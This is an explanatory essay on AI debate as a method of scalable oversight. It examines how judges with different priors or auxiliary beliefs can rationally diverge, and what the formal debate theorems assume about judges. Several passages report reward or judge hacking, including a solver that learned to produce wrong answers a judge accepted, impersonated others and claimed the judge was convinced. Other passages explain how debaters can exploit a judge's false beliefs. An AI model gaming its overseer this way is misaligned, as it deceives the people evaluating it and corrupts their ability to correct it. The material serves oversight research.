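# AI debate and judges who rationally diverge on the same evidence

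## How AI debate works and how a judge updates on evidence

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that the true answer will win. Developers can use the verdict to answer the question or as a training reward, which teaches the systems to argue in whatever way wins.

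Suppose two AI systems debate whether a town's tap water is safe to drink. One cites a study by the national health agency, which found lead within the legal limit in every home it sampled. The other replies that nobody should trust the researchers, because they answer to the ministry that runs the waterworks and the agency has published reassuring studies before when it had something to hide. A judge who trusts the agency dismisses the accusation and becomes more confident that the water is safe. Another judge, who already suspected the agency, reasons that the ministry would have little reason to order such a study if its pipes were clean, and becomes more confident that the water is unsafe. Both judges read the whole debate and reason without error, yet they reach opposite verdicts.

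That case is imaginary, but real transcripts have similar ingredients. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, print a debate on the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19. One debater cited a British study in which 43% of male plasma donors had enough antibodies to enter a trial, against 29% of female donors. The other granted the early difference and argued that men's antibodies fade faster. The human judge, a sceptic about mainstream views of COVID-19, started at "false" with a confidence of 53 out of 100 and finished at "true" with 78. The fact-checkers' label for the claim was "false", so the debate moved this judge from the right answer to the wrong one. (One can sympathise. The case for "false" rested on reading "higher levels" as "lastingly higher levels".)

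### The procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at OpenAI and described it as a game:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

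In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments instead assign one right answer and one wrong one, so that experimenters can count how often the right one wins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, had both write at the same time, and ran every debate in both orders in case judges favour whoever appears first. Rahman's judges could question the debaters between rounds.

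In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for a probability on each answer at every turn. They scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a debater scores 0 if the judge ends up certain of their answer and −1 if the judge ends at 0.5. The judge's own score was the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rewards judges for reporting their real beliefs and for stopping when another round would add little.

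Training runs use a simpler procedure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model at Google DeepMind play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution. A weaker judge model voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to produce responses that had received higher rewards. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results, so the correctness of a solution could affect the reward only through the judge's votes.

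### Why anyone would train a system this way

People can train a system by demonstration when they can do the task themselves. When they can't, they may still recognise success. For example, few engineers could program a robot's backflip by hand, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. Training becomes harder when people can neither do the task nor grade it. In *Writeup*, their account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

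Debate adds a second expert with an incentive to expose the first expert's errors. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every relevant consideration, and does not need to, because two strong opponents will steer towards the consideration that decides the question. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets an idealised judge answer questions far beyond those it could check unaided. For real judges, they based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they called empirical.

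They also saw that debate might fail if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, because Bob's best reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. More capable debaters would not obviously help, since the obstacle is what the judge believes.

### Consultancy

An experiment needs a condition with only one debater to test whether the second adds anything. The usual choice is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. They meant it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who cannot tell true from false will teach a model to sound truthful. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the consultant twice as much space as each debater.

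The debaters and consultants were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, arguing about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a judge in a consultancy is in roughly the same position as anyone who asks a chatbot a question and has to decide whether to accept the answer. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, however, the consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time.

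The stories in the 2023 experiment were fiction, so judges had almost nothing to go on beforehand, and in 91% of debates they started with a probability between 45% and 55%. The ten-point advantage was therefore measured mostly on judges who had no opinion at the start, unlike the suspicious judge of the water study.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a rational judge with an opinion should revise it. The judge's probability for a claim before hearing the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Write the rule once for the claim C and once for its negation, divide one by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence E cancels:

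$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Whatever the judge's prior, a ratio above 1 raises the judge's probability that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

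Now suppose both judges in the water debate trust the agency equally. Both think a study like this one would appear with probability 0.8 if the water is safe and 0.2 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 4. They differ only in what they believed about the water beforehand.

The judge with a prior of 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives 36 to 1, a posterior of 36/37, or about 0.97. The judge with a prior of 0.1 starts at 1 to 9 and arrives at 4 to 9, a posterior of 4/13, or about 0.31. Both judges' odds of "safe" rise by the same factor, but the first judge's verdict would be safe and the second's unsafe.

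The second judge would change sides only if the likelihood ratio exceeded 9. Weaker evidence, in either direction, leaves both judges' verdicts unchanged. If the study had found dangerous lead levels, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for "safe", the first judge's probability of "safe" would have dropped only to 0.69, and the judge would still have said "safe". One of the two judges is right, but already held the correct verdict before the debate. Neither verdict tracks the truth in this debate, because both would have been the same had the truth been different.

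The debaters' scores also depend on the judge. If the water is safe, Michael's scoring rule gives the honest debater about −0.04 with the first judge and −1.70 with the second, even though the debater says exactly the same words to both.

### Persistent disagreement and divergence

The judges in this calculation still disagree at the end because their priors outweigh the evidence, but the same evidence moves them in the same direction, which is parallel updating. In the opening story, one judge became more confident that the water was safe and the other more confident that it was not. This is divergence, which much of the literature calls belief polarization. Parallel updating requires only that the judges have different priors about the claim, whereas divergence requires them to disagree about what the evidence means, so that the likelihood ratio is above 1 for one judge and below 1 for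 the other.

| Likelihood ratio each judge uses | Prior 0.9 becomes | Prior 0.1 becomes | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 4 | 0.97 | 0.31 | Parallel |
| First uses 4, second uses 1/4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Divergence |

The verdicts are the same in both rows, so an experimenter who recorded only the verdicts could not tell which case had occurred. In the first row, a few more independent studies of the same strength would persuade the second judge. In the second row, each new study would increase the disagreement if the judges kept interpreting such studies as they did this one.

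A judge falls in the second row only if they think the agency's reassurance is more likely when the water is bad. Simple distrust is not enough, because a judge who thinks the agency would publish the same reassurance whatever the pipes contained has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not update. Moving the other way takes an auxiliary belief, which is a belief about something other than the disputed claim (here, the agency's motives) that changes what the evidence means. Relying on such a belief is surely sometimes rationalisation, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that some cases in which people with opposing priors both grow more confident after seeing the same data fit a normative account of belief revision. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, who thinks that standard Bayesian models miss other aspects of polarization, likewise lists persistent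 disagreement and divergent updating as separate features that such models can explain (*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*).

Irving and colleagues used "convergence" in yet another sense, to mean that a single judge's opinion settles down as a debate goes on. They considered a debate a failure if every new statement, even at the end, swung the judge to the other side. Two judges of the same debate can both converge in this sense and still settle on opposite answers.

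### Does debate need judges who agree?

If a question has one right answer, two judges who give different verdicts cannot both be right. A debate protocol that is reliable for every judge would therefore lead all judges to the same verdict, though their probabilities may differ. For example, a judge who gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and a judge who gives it 0.99 would both choose that answer.

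No protocol will be right every time, but disagreement between judges still sets a minimum for their average error rate. When a debate has two possible answers and two judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of debates, their error rates must average at least 15%. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges who find the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Any two judges who meet that target on the same set of debates must agree on more than 80% of them.

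Debate only needs to work for the judges a developer employs, which is a much weaker requirement than working for every judge. But the developer still has to choose those judges, and on questions it cannot answer itself, it may have no independent way to know whose background beliefs are sound. It also cannot easily do without human judgement altogether. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, and they list biased, context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. It therefore matters how often rational judges diverge over real debates, and which properties of a judge lead to correct verdicts.

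Judges who agree can also be wrong. If two judges both start with a prior of 0.1 for a true claim and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in its favor, both will update to about 0.31 and judge the claim false. Asking the same judges again, or more judges like them, would repeat the mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by sampling enough of them, from systematic error. Systematic error recurs on the same kind of question, so the protocol has to handle it in some other way.

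Kenton's training runs show how a model can exploit such errors. Averaging eight votes from one judge model reduces noise, but when the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call judge hacking. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts in line with the answer key for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy on unseen problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. This result depended on a word limit, because in early runs without one, the critic won almost every exchange by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured.

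Requiring judges to agree can make them less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one AI model to reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion.

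## What the formal theory of debate assumes about the judge

Formal models of debate contain only one judge, so they don't assume that judges converge. In the earliest model, the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Later models replace this algorithm with a source of human answers, which may be fixed or random. If that source represents a group of people, some of the models' mathematical conditions become conditions on how much those people agree.

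### The 2018 argument

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that reads a question and the debate about it, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she has a statement that no reply from Bob can overturn. In longer debates the two conditions alternate:

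$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Here q is the question. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, after which H outputs 1. On its own, H can decide only problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. With a polynomial number of statements and optimal play, the same kind of judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the statement that does best against the strongest possible reply.

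Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a billion. Alice states a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number. The example shows that lying might be harder than refuting a lie, because Alice has to defend whichever part Bob picks, and he needs only one false part.

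Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer. The judge is chosen after the problem, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a judge who is already in place. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a count of primes, and the judge believes that 57 (3 × 19) is prime. If Alice states the true count, she loses, because Bob steers the debate to 57. Her best play is to state a count that is one too high. A judge with a different false belief would lead the same two debaters to a different count.

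Irving and colleagues knew that their model left this out, and wrote that it treats judges as "limited but free of error." They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They hoped that there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but left open whether people are above it. (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits a similar threshold to Irving and Askell in 2019.) They also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

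A threshold ranks judges on a single scale from worse to better. Such a scale can describe a judge who loses track of a long proof, but not the difference between the two judges of the water study, who reason equally well and differ in whom they trust.

In the 2018 paper's one experiment, optimal play removed most of a flawed judge's errors, but a liar could still win by exploiting the rest. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and took turns revealing six pixels in total to a classifier, which saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after debates. Its errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 easily passed for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels,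 so the honest debater could not point to a black spot where an 8 would be white.

### A program that consults people

Because no one can inspect human judgement as they could an algorithm's code, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models it as an oracle, H, a black box that answers any question in one step. A program, M, sets out the steps for answering the overall question and queries H whenever it needs to ask a person something.

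One example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M is the plan: search for studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a question for H. Putting every such question to people would cost too much, so debate serves as a shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of this work, describes the goal as giving the AI systems the same incentives that unlimited human judgement would. The correct answer in the model is therefore defined as whatever M would output if H answered every question.

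In the simplest version, H has one fixed answer to each question. Alice writes out every step of M, including her predictions of H's answers. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the verifier checks that step with at most one question to H. The honest debater needs little more computation than M, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 model allowed both debaters unlimited power, so it was unclear whether real systems could play the honest strategy.

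People do not always give the same answer, so the main theorem uses a random H, which maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. Each response is an independent draw from that distribution. Alice now predicts probabilities. Suppose she says that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4, and Bob objects. Human raters then answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The study's actual quality affects whether she wins only through the raters' answers.

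Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, which repeated debates can raise. The proof needs debaters who can predict H accurately, and it needs two properties of M. First, M must output the right answer with probability above 2/3. Second, M must not be too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. If two oracles H and H′ never differ by more than δ in their probability of answering yes, then

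$$\left|P(M^{H}=\text{yes})-P(M^{H'}=\text{yes})\right| < K\delta$$

for some number K. When K stays fixed, so does the number of human judgements, however long M is. Fixed does not mean small: with K equal to 1, the protocol as printed draws about 20 million answers to settle one disputed oracle query. (That number comes from the safety margins of the proof, and the authors' computer-checked version uses other constants.) They left open what happens when H is simply wrong about some questions. A later protocol, discussed further on, tolerates a limited fraction of wrong answers.

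### Where disagreement enters

H takes a question as its only input. It has no second input for who is answering. If the raters fall into groups, with a share $w_j$ of them answering according to $H_j$, then a question to a randomly chosen rater gets an answer from the mixture

$$H(x)=\sum_j w_j H_j(x)$$

Alice's 3/4 could mean that each rater would see a flaw three times out of four, or that three quarters of raters always see one and the rest never do. A single answer from each rater cannot tell these cases apart, and the model treats both as noise. Asking the same people again would tell them apart, because raters would change their answers only in the first case.

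The difference matters when one person judges more than one step. The theorem relies on independent draws, but a judge who distrusts the health agency in the first round will distrust it in the fifth, so repeating the debate before the same judge adds little.

Using a fresh rater for every question restores independence, but the answers can then form a combination that no rater believes. Suppose half the raters trust the agency and half do not, and M's two questions are whether the agency's study of the north of the town is reliable and whether its study of the south is. Every rater would say yes to both or no to both. With a different rater for each question, half of all runs end with one study accepted and the other rejected.

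The closest thing to a convergence assumption is the requirement that M be right more than two-thirds of the time. People may disagree about any single question as long as M turns their answers into the same output that often. If the verdict on the tap water depends on whether the agency is honest, and the raters split evenly, M outputs "safe" half the time and the theorem does not apply. If they split 60–40, M could produce the same output almost every time by polling many raters and going with the majority, but this would increase K, and the output would reflect the majority's opinion of the agency.

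The sensitivity condition does not help with divergence either, because it only protects against replacing one judge with another who answers slightly differently. The diverging judges in the water study ended with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 for "safe". If those are also their chances of answering yes, δ is 0.94, and the condition permits almost any change in the output even when K is 1.

### Prover-estimator debate

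Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step that a person could check, which may be far too many. Recursive debate avoids this by letting her break a claim into a few subclaims, then break one of those into smaller ones, until a person can judge what is left. But it is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows one of her subclaims is false. But he cannot tell which, because that would mean factoring the number.

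*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. Alice, the prover, chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error. When one subclaim in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a probability of 0.9, and Alice can expect to gain very little by challenging him. H enters in the last round, where its answer settles whether Bob's final probability was too high or too low.

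An honest Alice can win under this protocol if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning two of the eight at random gives each a 1/4 chance of being overturned and is certain to destroy the majority, so here ρ is 4. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since an honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average. (The original main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which three later co-authors found and fixed.)

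Stability concerns small errors in subclaims. A judge who distrusts the agency behind all eight favourable studies rejects them all. Error is then certain, and the bound ρε no longer constrains the result. In the model, this would not count as an error, because the correct answer at the lowest level is defined as whatever H says, and H gives one fixed answer to each question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still represents human judgement this way.

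The guarantee is also weak if H can be wrong. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. One wrong answer from H in the last round can reduce her payoff by up to 1. So if H is wrong on more than one in 256 of the final questions that debates reach, she can lose her guaranteed payoff.

### The safety case

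A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty through debate. They explicitly assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates actually put to people. They expect random errors to average out during training, which leaves systematic error. This error must be limited both in people's judgements, compared with reality, and in the AI model that imitates them, compared with those judgements.

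Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to test for systematic error in human judgements. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though success there may not carry over to other fields. In other fields, they can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements and expect less bias in AI research than in most fields. Even so, they rank good human input among the hardest parts of the case, and they do not think the whole argument is strong with current techniques.

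In a table of definitions, they note that H "could be an average or sample of multiple human judges." That is a reasonable way to handle noise. With stable disagreement the result depends on who is in the sample. Take a debate in which a share s of the judges always side with the truth and the rest never do, and pay the honest debater 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The expected reward for honesty is

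$$s\times 1+(1-s)\times(-1)=2s-1$$

At s = 0.6 this is +0.2, and at s = 0.4 it is −0.2. Individual rewards look equally noisy in both cases. Training averages out the noise but keeps the sign, so at s = 0.4 longer training reinforces the false answer. Disagreement among judges is therefore harmless to training only if the judges who are right outnumber the others on the kind of question being asked.

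### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate a verifier must read. Suppose the question comes down to a computation with s elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The verifier reads the address, the result of that step and its two inputs, which takes $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or about 23 for a million steps. More generally, they proved that for every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the verifier must read needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length.

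Most of those 23 bits specify which step to check. The verifier then makes a single judgement, whether that step follows from its inputs, and in the model it never gets this wrong. The paper lists as an open problem how the count changes when the protocol requires asking people about their values.

This saves scarce human time, but it makes the verdict depend on a step that one of the debaters chose. Suppose a judge checks 99% of steps correctly. In a computation of a million steps, this judge would get 10,000 wrong. Even if Alice's computation is correct, Bob can win by pointing to any of those 10,000. The judge's high average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the debaters do not pick steps at random. A false auxiliary belief is especially easy to exploit, since it produces errors on every step that depends on it.

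This is a form of judge hacking, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata warned in 2026 could occur in recursive debate. The training runs by Kenton and colleagues were not recursive, but they show how a weak judge fares against a model that is learning to win. When the judge was weaker, its verdicts matched the answer key much less well. Giving the solver a rebuttal after the critic's attack raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge without a rebuttal, but the match between verdicts and answer key started lower and declined at a similar rate. When the solver trained without a critic, it began to use impersonation and to announce that the judge was convinced.

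### A comparison from economics

Economists had already studied whether rival parties can inform someone who knows less than they do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who try to influence a decision by presenting verifiable information, which they can withhold but not forge. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need them to compete, because the missing facts can be inferred from a party's silence. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare.

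Suppose the waterworks has lead measurements for every home and publishes only the low ones. A sophisticated reader assumes the worst about the missing homes, while a naive reader doesn't notice that any are missing. If a rival who wants the opposite verdict has the same measurements, they will publish the rest, and the naive reader will then have them all.

Debate meets the condition of opposed interests, but verifiability is harder to achieve. Anyone can check the agency's lead measurements. The accusation against the agency, however, is partly about motives, which neither debater can settle with a measurement. Milgrom and Roberts's result is also about getting the facts to the decision-maker, who must then know what they imply. The two judges of the water study had the same facts but disagreed about what they implied.

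## Why rational judges can move apart on the same evidence

The two judges of the water study moved apart because they held different auxiliary beliefs about the agency's motives. Jern and colleagues showed which combinations of beliefs allow two people to move in opposite directions and which rule it out. They were writing about psychology experiments, but their analysis applies to any two people who see the same evidence, including two judges of one debate.

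### Contrary and parallel updating

Suppose that A and B both learn some data D that bear on a hypothesis H. (In the debate models, H was a source of human answers. Here it is the claim in dispute.) Contrary updating occurs when one person's probability for H rises and the other's falls:

$$[P_A(H\mid D)-P_A(H)]\times[P_B(H\mid D)-P_B(H)]<0$$

The product is positive when both people move the same way, which is parallel updating. Contrary updating includes both divergence and convergence, in which the more confident person loses confidence and the doubter gains some, bringing them closer together. Psychologists had often called convergence reasonable and divergence irrational. Jern and colleagues found that any arrangement of beliefs that lets rational people converge can also make them diverge.

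One of their examples is an unfinished chess game that Smith and Jones left in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob (onlookers here, not debaters) glance at the board and agree that white is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

Suppose the stronger player is ahead at this stage in 80% of games. If Alice is certain that Smith has white, she gives White's lead a probability of 0.8 if Smith is stronger and 0.2 if Jones is, so her likelihood ratio for "Smith is stronger" is 4. Bob is certain that Jones has white, so his ratio is 1/4. If both started with a probability of 0.5 that Smith is stronger, Alice ends at 0.8 and Bob at 0.2, although they know the same amount about chess and read the board in the same way.

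### Two families of networks

Jern and colleagues described such cases with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the value of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Every node has a table of those probabilities. A node with no incoming arrows is a root, and its table is just a prior. In the chess example, "who is stronger" (H) and "who has white" (V) are both roots, and each has an arrow to the position on the board (D). Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination:

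$$P(H,V,D)=P(H)\,P(V)\,P(D\mid H,V)$$

The analysis assumes the two people share the diagram and all the tables except the priors at the roots. They agree on what evidence would mean in any given circumstances, and disagree only about what the circumstances are.

In the simplest network, a single arrow runs from H to D. Both people then use the same likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction. Adding a third variable doesn't always change this. Let H be "the tap water is safe", D the result of a lead test, and V the age of the pipes, which affects the test only by affecting the water. Two people who disagree about the pipes will disagree about the water before the test, but if someone told them that the water was safe, they would expect the same test result. Jern and colleagues call networks like this Family 1. Contrary updating is impossible in them because every path from a root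 to the evidence runs through the hypothesis.

In Family 2, at least one path from a root reaches the evidence without passing through the hypothesis. In the chess game, the path from "who has white" to the board does this. Telling both onlookers that Smith is stronger would still leave them expecting different positions, because each fills in the missing variable from their own beliefs:

$$P(D\mid H)=\sum_v P(v\mid H)\,P(D\mid H,v)$$

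The last factor is common to both people, but $P(v\mid H)$ is personal, so their likelihood ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1.

The proof for Family 1 adds a node that represents which person is reasoning, with arrows to all the roots, so changing its value switches from one person's priors to the other's. If every path to D goes through H, then once H is fixed, the switch does not affect D, so the two people's likelihood ratios are equal. The proof works for networks of any size when there are only two hypotheses. Jern and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that nearly all other networks permit contrary updating for some choice of tables.

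The number of values a variable can take also matters. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the analysis by Jern, Chang and Kemp, proves that people cannot diverge if V is the only link between H and D and has just two values. Evidence then moves both people's beliefs about V the same way, so their beliefs about H also move the same way. If V has four values, they can diverge.

### One study for and one against

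In a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved apart after reading one study on each side. Jern and colleagues built a network in which that would be rational. H is the claim that the death penalty deters crime, and V is the claim that the consensus among experts says it does. The table gives the probability that a study finds deterrence:

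| | It deters | It does not deter |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think it deters | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Experts think it does not | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A study's result is correct nine times out of ten when the experts are right, but only half the time when they are wrong, because their bias then makes a wrong result more likely.

Alice thinks that the death penalty deters ($P(H)=0.8$) but that most experts deny it ($P(V)=0.2$). Bob has the reverse beliefs ($P(H)=0.2$ and $P(V)=0.8$). Both therefore think that most experts disagree with them. They then read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not.

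If the experts are right, this pair of results has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Alice doesn't know which is the case, so she averages over her beliefs about the experts:

$$P(\text{pair}\mid H)=0.2\times0.09+0.8\times0.25=0.218$$

$$P(\text{pair}\mid \text{not }H)=0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.09=0.122$$

Her likelihood ratio is 0.218/0.122, or about 1.79, which raises her prior odds of 4 to 1 to about 7.15 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.88. Bob's two averages are swapped, so his likelihood ratio is about 0.56. His prior odds of 1 to 4 fall to about 0.14 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.12.

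The two studies conflict, which is more likely when the experts are wrong, so Alice and Bob both raise their probability that the experts are wrong from 0.68 to 0.86. Alice thinks the experts deny that the death penalty deters crime, so she concludes that it probably does, while Bob thinks the experts affirm deterrence and concludes that it probably doesn't.

The divergence is also invisible if one looks at the studies one at a time:

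| | At the start | After the study that finds deterrence | After the study that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Bob | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The first study moves both of them up and the second moves both of them down. They move apart overall because Alice responds more to the first and Bob more to the second.

Because H and V are separate roots in this network, learning what the experts think would not, by itself, change either person's mind about deterrence. This is implausible, since most people would treat an expert consensus as at least some evidence.

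### The same network as a debate

Two AI systems could debate whether the death penalty deters crime, with Alice and Bob as judges. One debater would cite the favourable study and the other would reply with the unfavourable one. A turn-by-turn record of the judges' probabilities, like the one Michael and colleagues kept, would show parallel updating at each turn but divergence over the whole debate. Alice would pick "deters" and Bob would pick "does not deter", as they would have without a debate.

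The debaters could change this by arguing about V. If one of them convinced both judges that the experts believe in deterrence, both judges would use a likelihood ratio of 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, for the pair of studies. Alice would fall to 0.59 and Bob to 0.08, which is parallel updating. The debater arguing against deterrence gains from this, and so has a reason to raise the point. Debate is supposed to work this way, but this requires both judges to believe what the debater says about the experts.

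If V is a source's honesty, a single study can divide the judges. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, a manager sees a job candidate listed in a directory of notable people and has to decide whether the candidate is qualified. If the directory is reputable, it lists a qualified person with probability 0.9 and an unqualified one with probability 0.1. If it is disreputable, the probability is 0.1 for a qualified person and 0.5 for an unqualified one, because mainly unqualified people would boast of appearing in it.

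The tap-water debate has the same structure. Suppose an honest agency publishes a reassuring study with probability 0.9 if the water is safe and 0.1 if it is not. A dishonest agency does so with probability 0.1 if the water is safe, since it has nothing to hide, and 0.5 if it is not. Both judges start with a 0.5 probability that the water is safe. After seeing a reassuring study, a judge who gives the agency a 90% chance of being honest raises that probability to 0.85, while a judge who gives it a 10% chance lowers it to 0.28.

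With these numbers, the study is evidence of safety for any judge who puts the chance that the source is honest above one third. An attack on the source can therefore reverse the study's effect. If it lowers a judge's trust from 0.6 to 0.3, the study becomes weak evidence that the water is unsafe.

### Judges who start undecided

The two water judges started with no opinion about the water and still reached opposite verdicts. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, trace this pattern to one-dimensional opinions that rest on two-dimensional information. Their example is a game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two hidden coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Two spectators each receive a private hint about the first coin, one "heads" and the other "tails". Neither hint helps to predict the winner, so both spectators still put the probability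 of a match at 0.5. Then both see a public hint that the second coin shows heads. If each hint is right three times out of four, the first spectator's probability rises to 0.625 and the other's falls to 0.375. They move further apart as the second coin becomes more certain, up to 0.75 and 0.25.

In the political version, a large country must decide whether to help rebels overthrow a foreign dictator. Its citizens can agree completely about news of the rebels and still disagree about the policy, because they formed different views of the dictator years earlier.

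Andreoni and Mylovanov also tested this on 48 students, who bet on which of two groups an urn belonged to. The answer depended on the contents of two compartments. Each student saw one private draw from the first compartment, then 14 public draws. When all the public draws came from the second compartment, students with different private draws increasingly bet on different answers. When the public draws came from both compartments, disagreement tended to fall.

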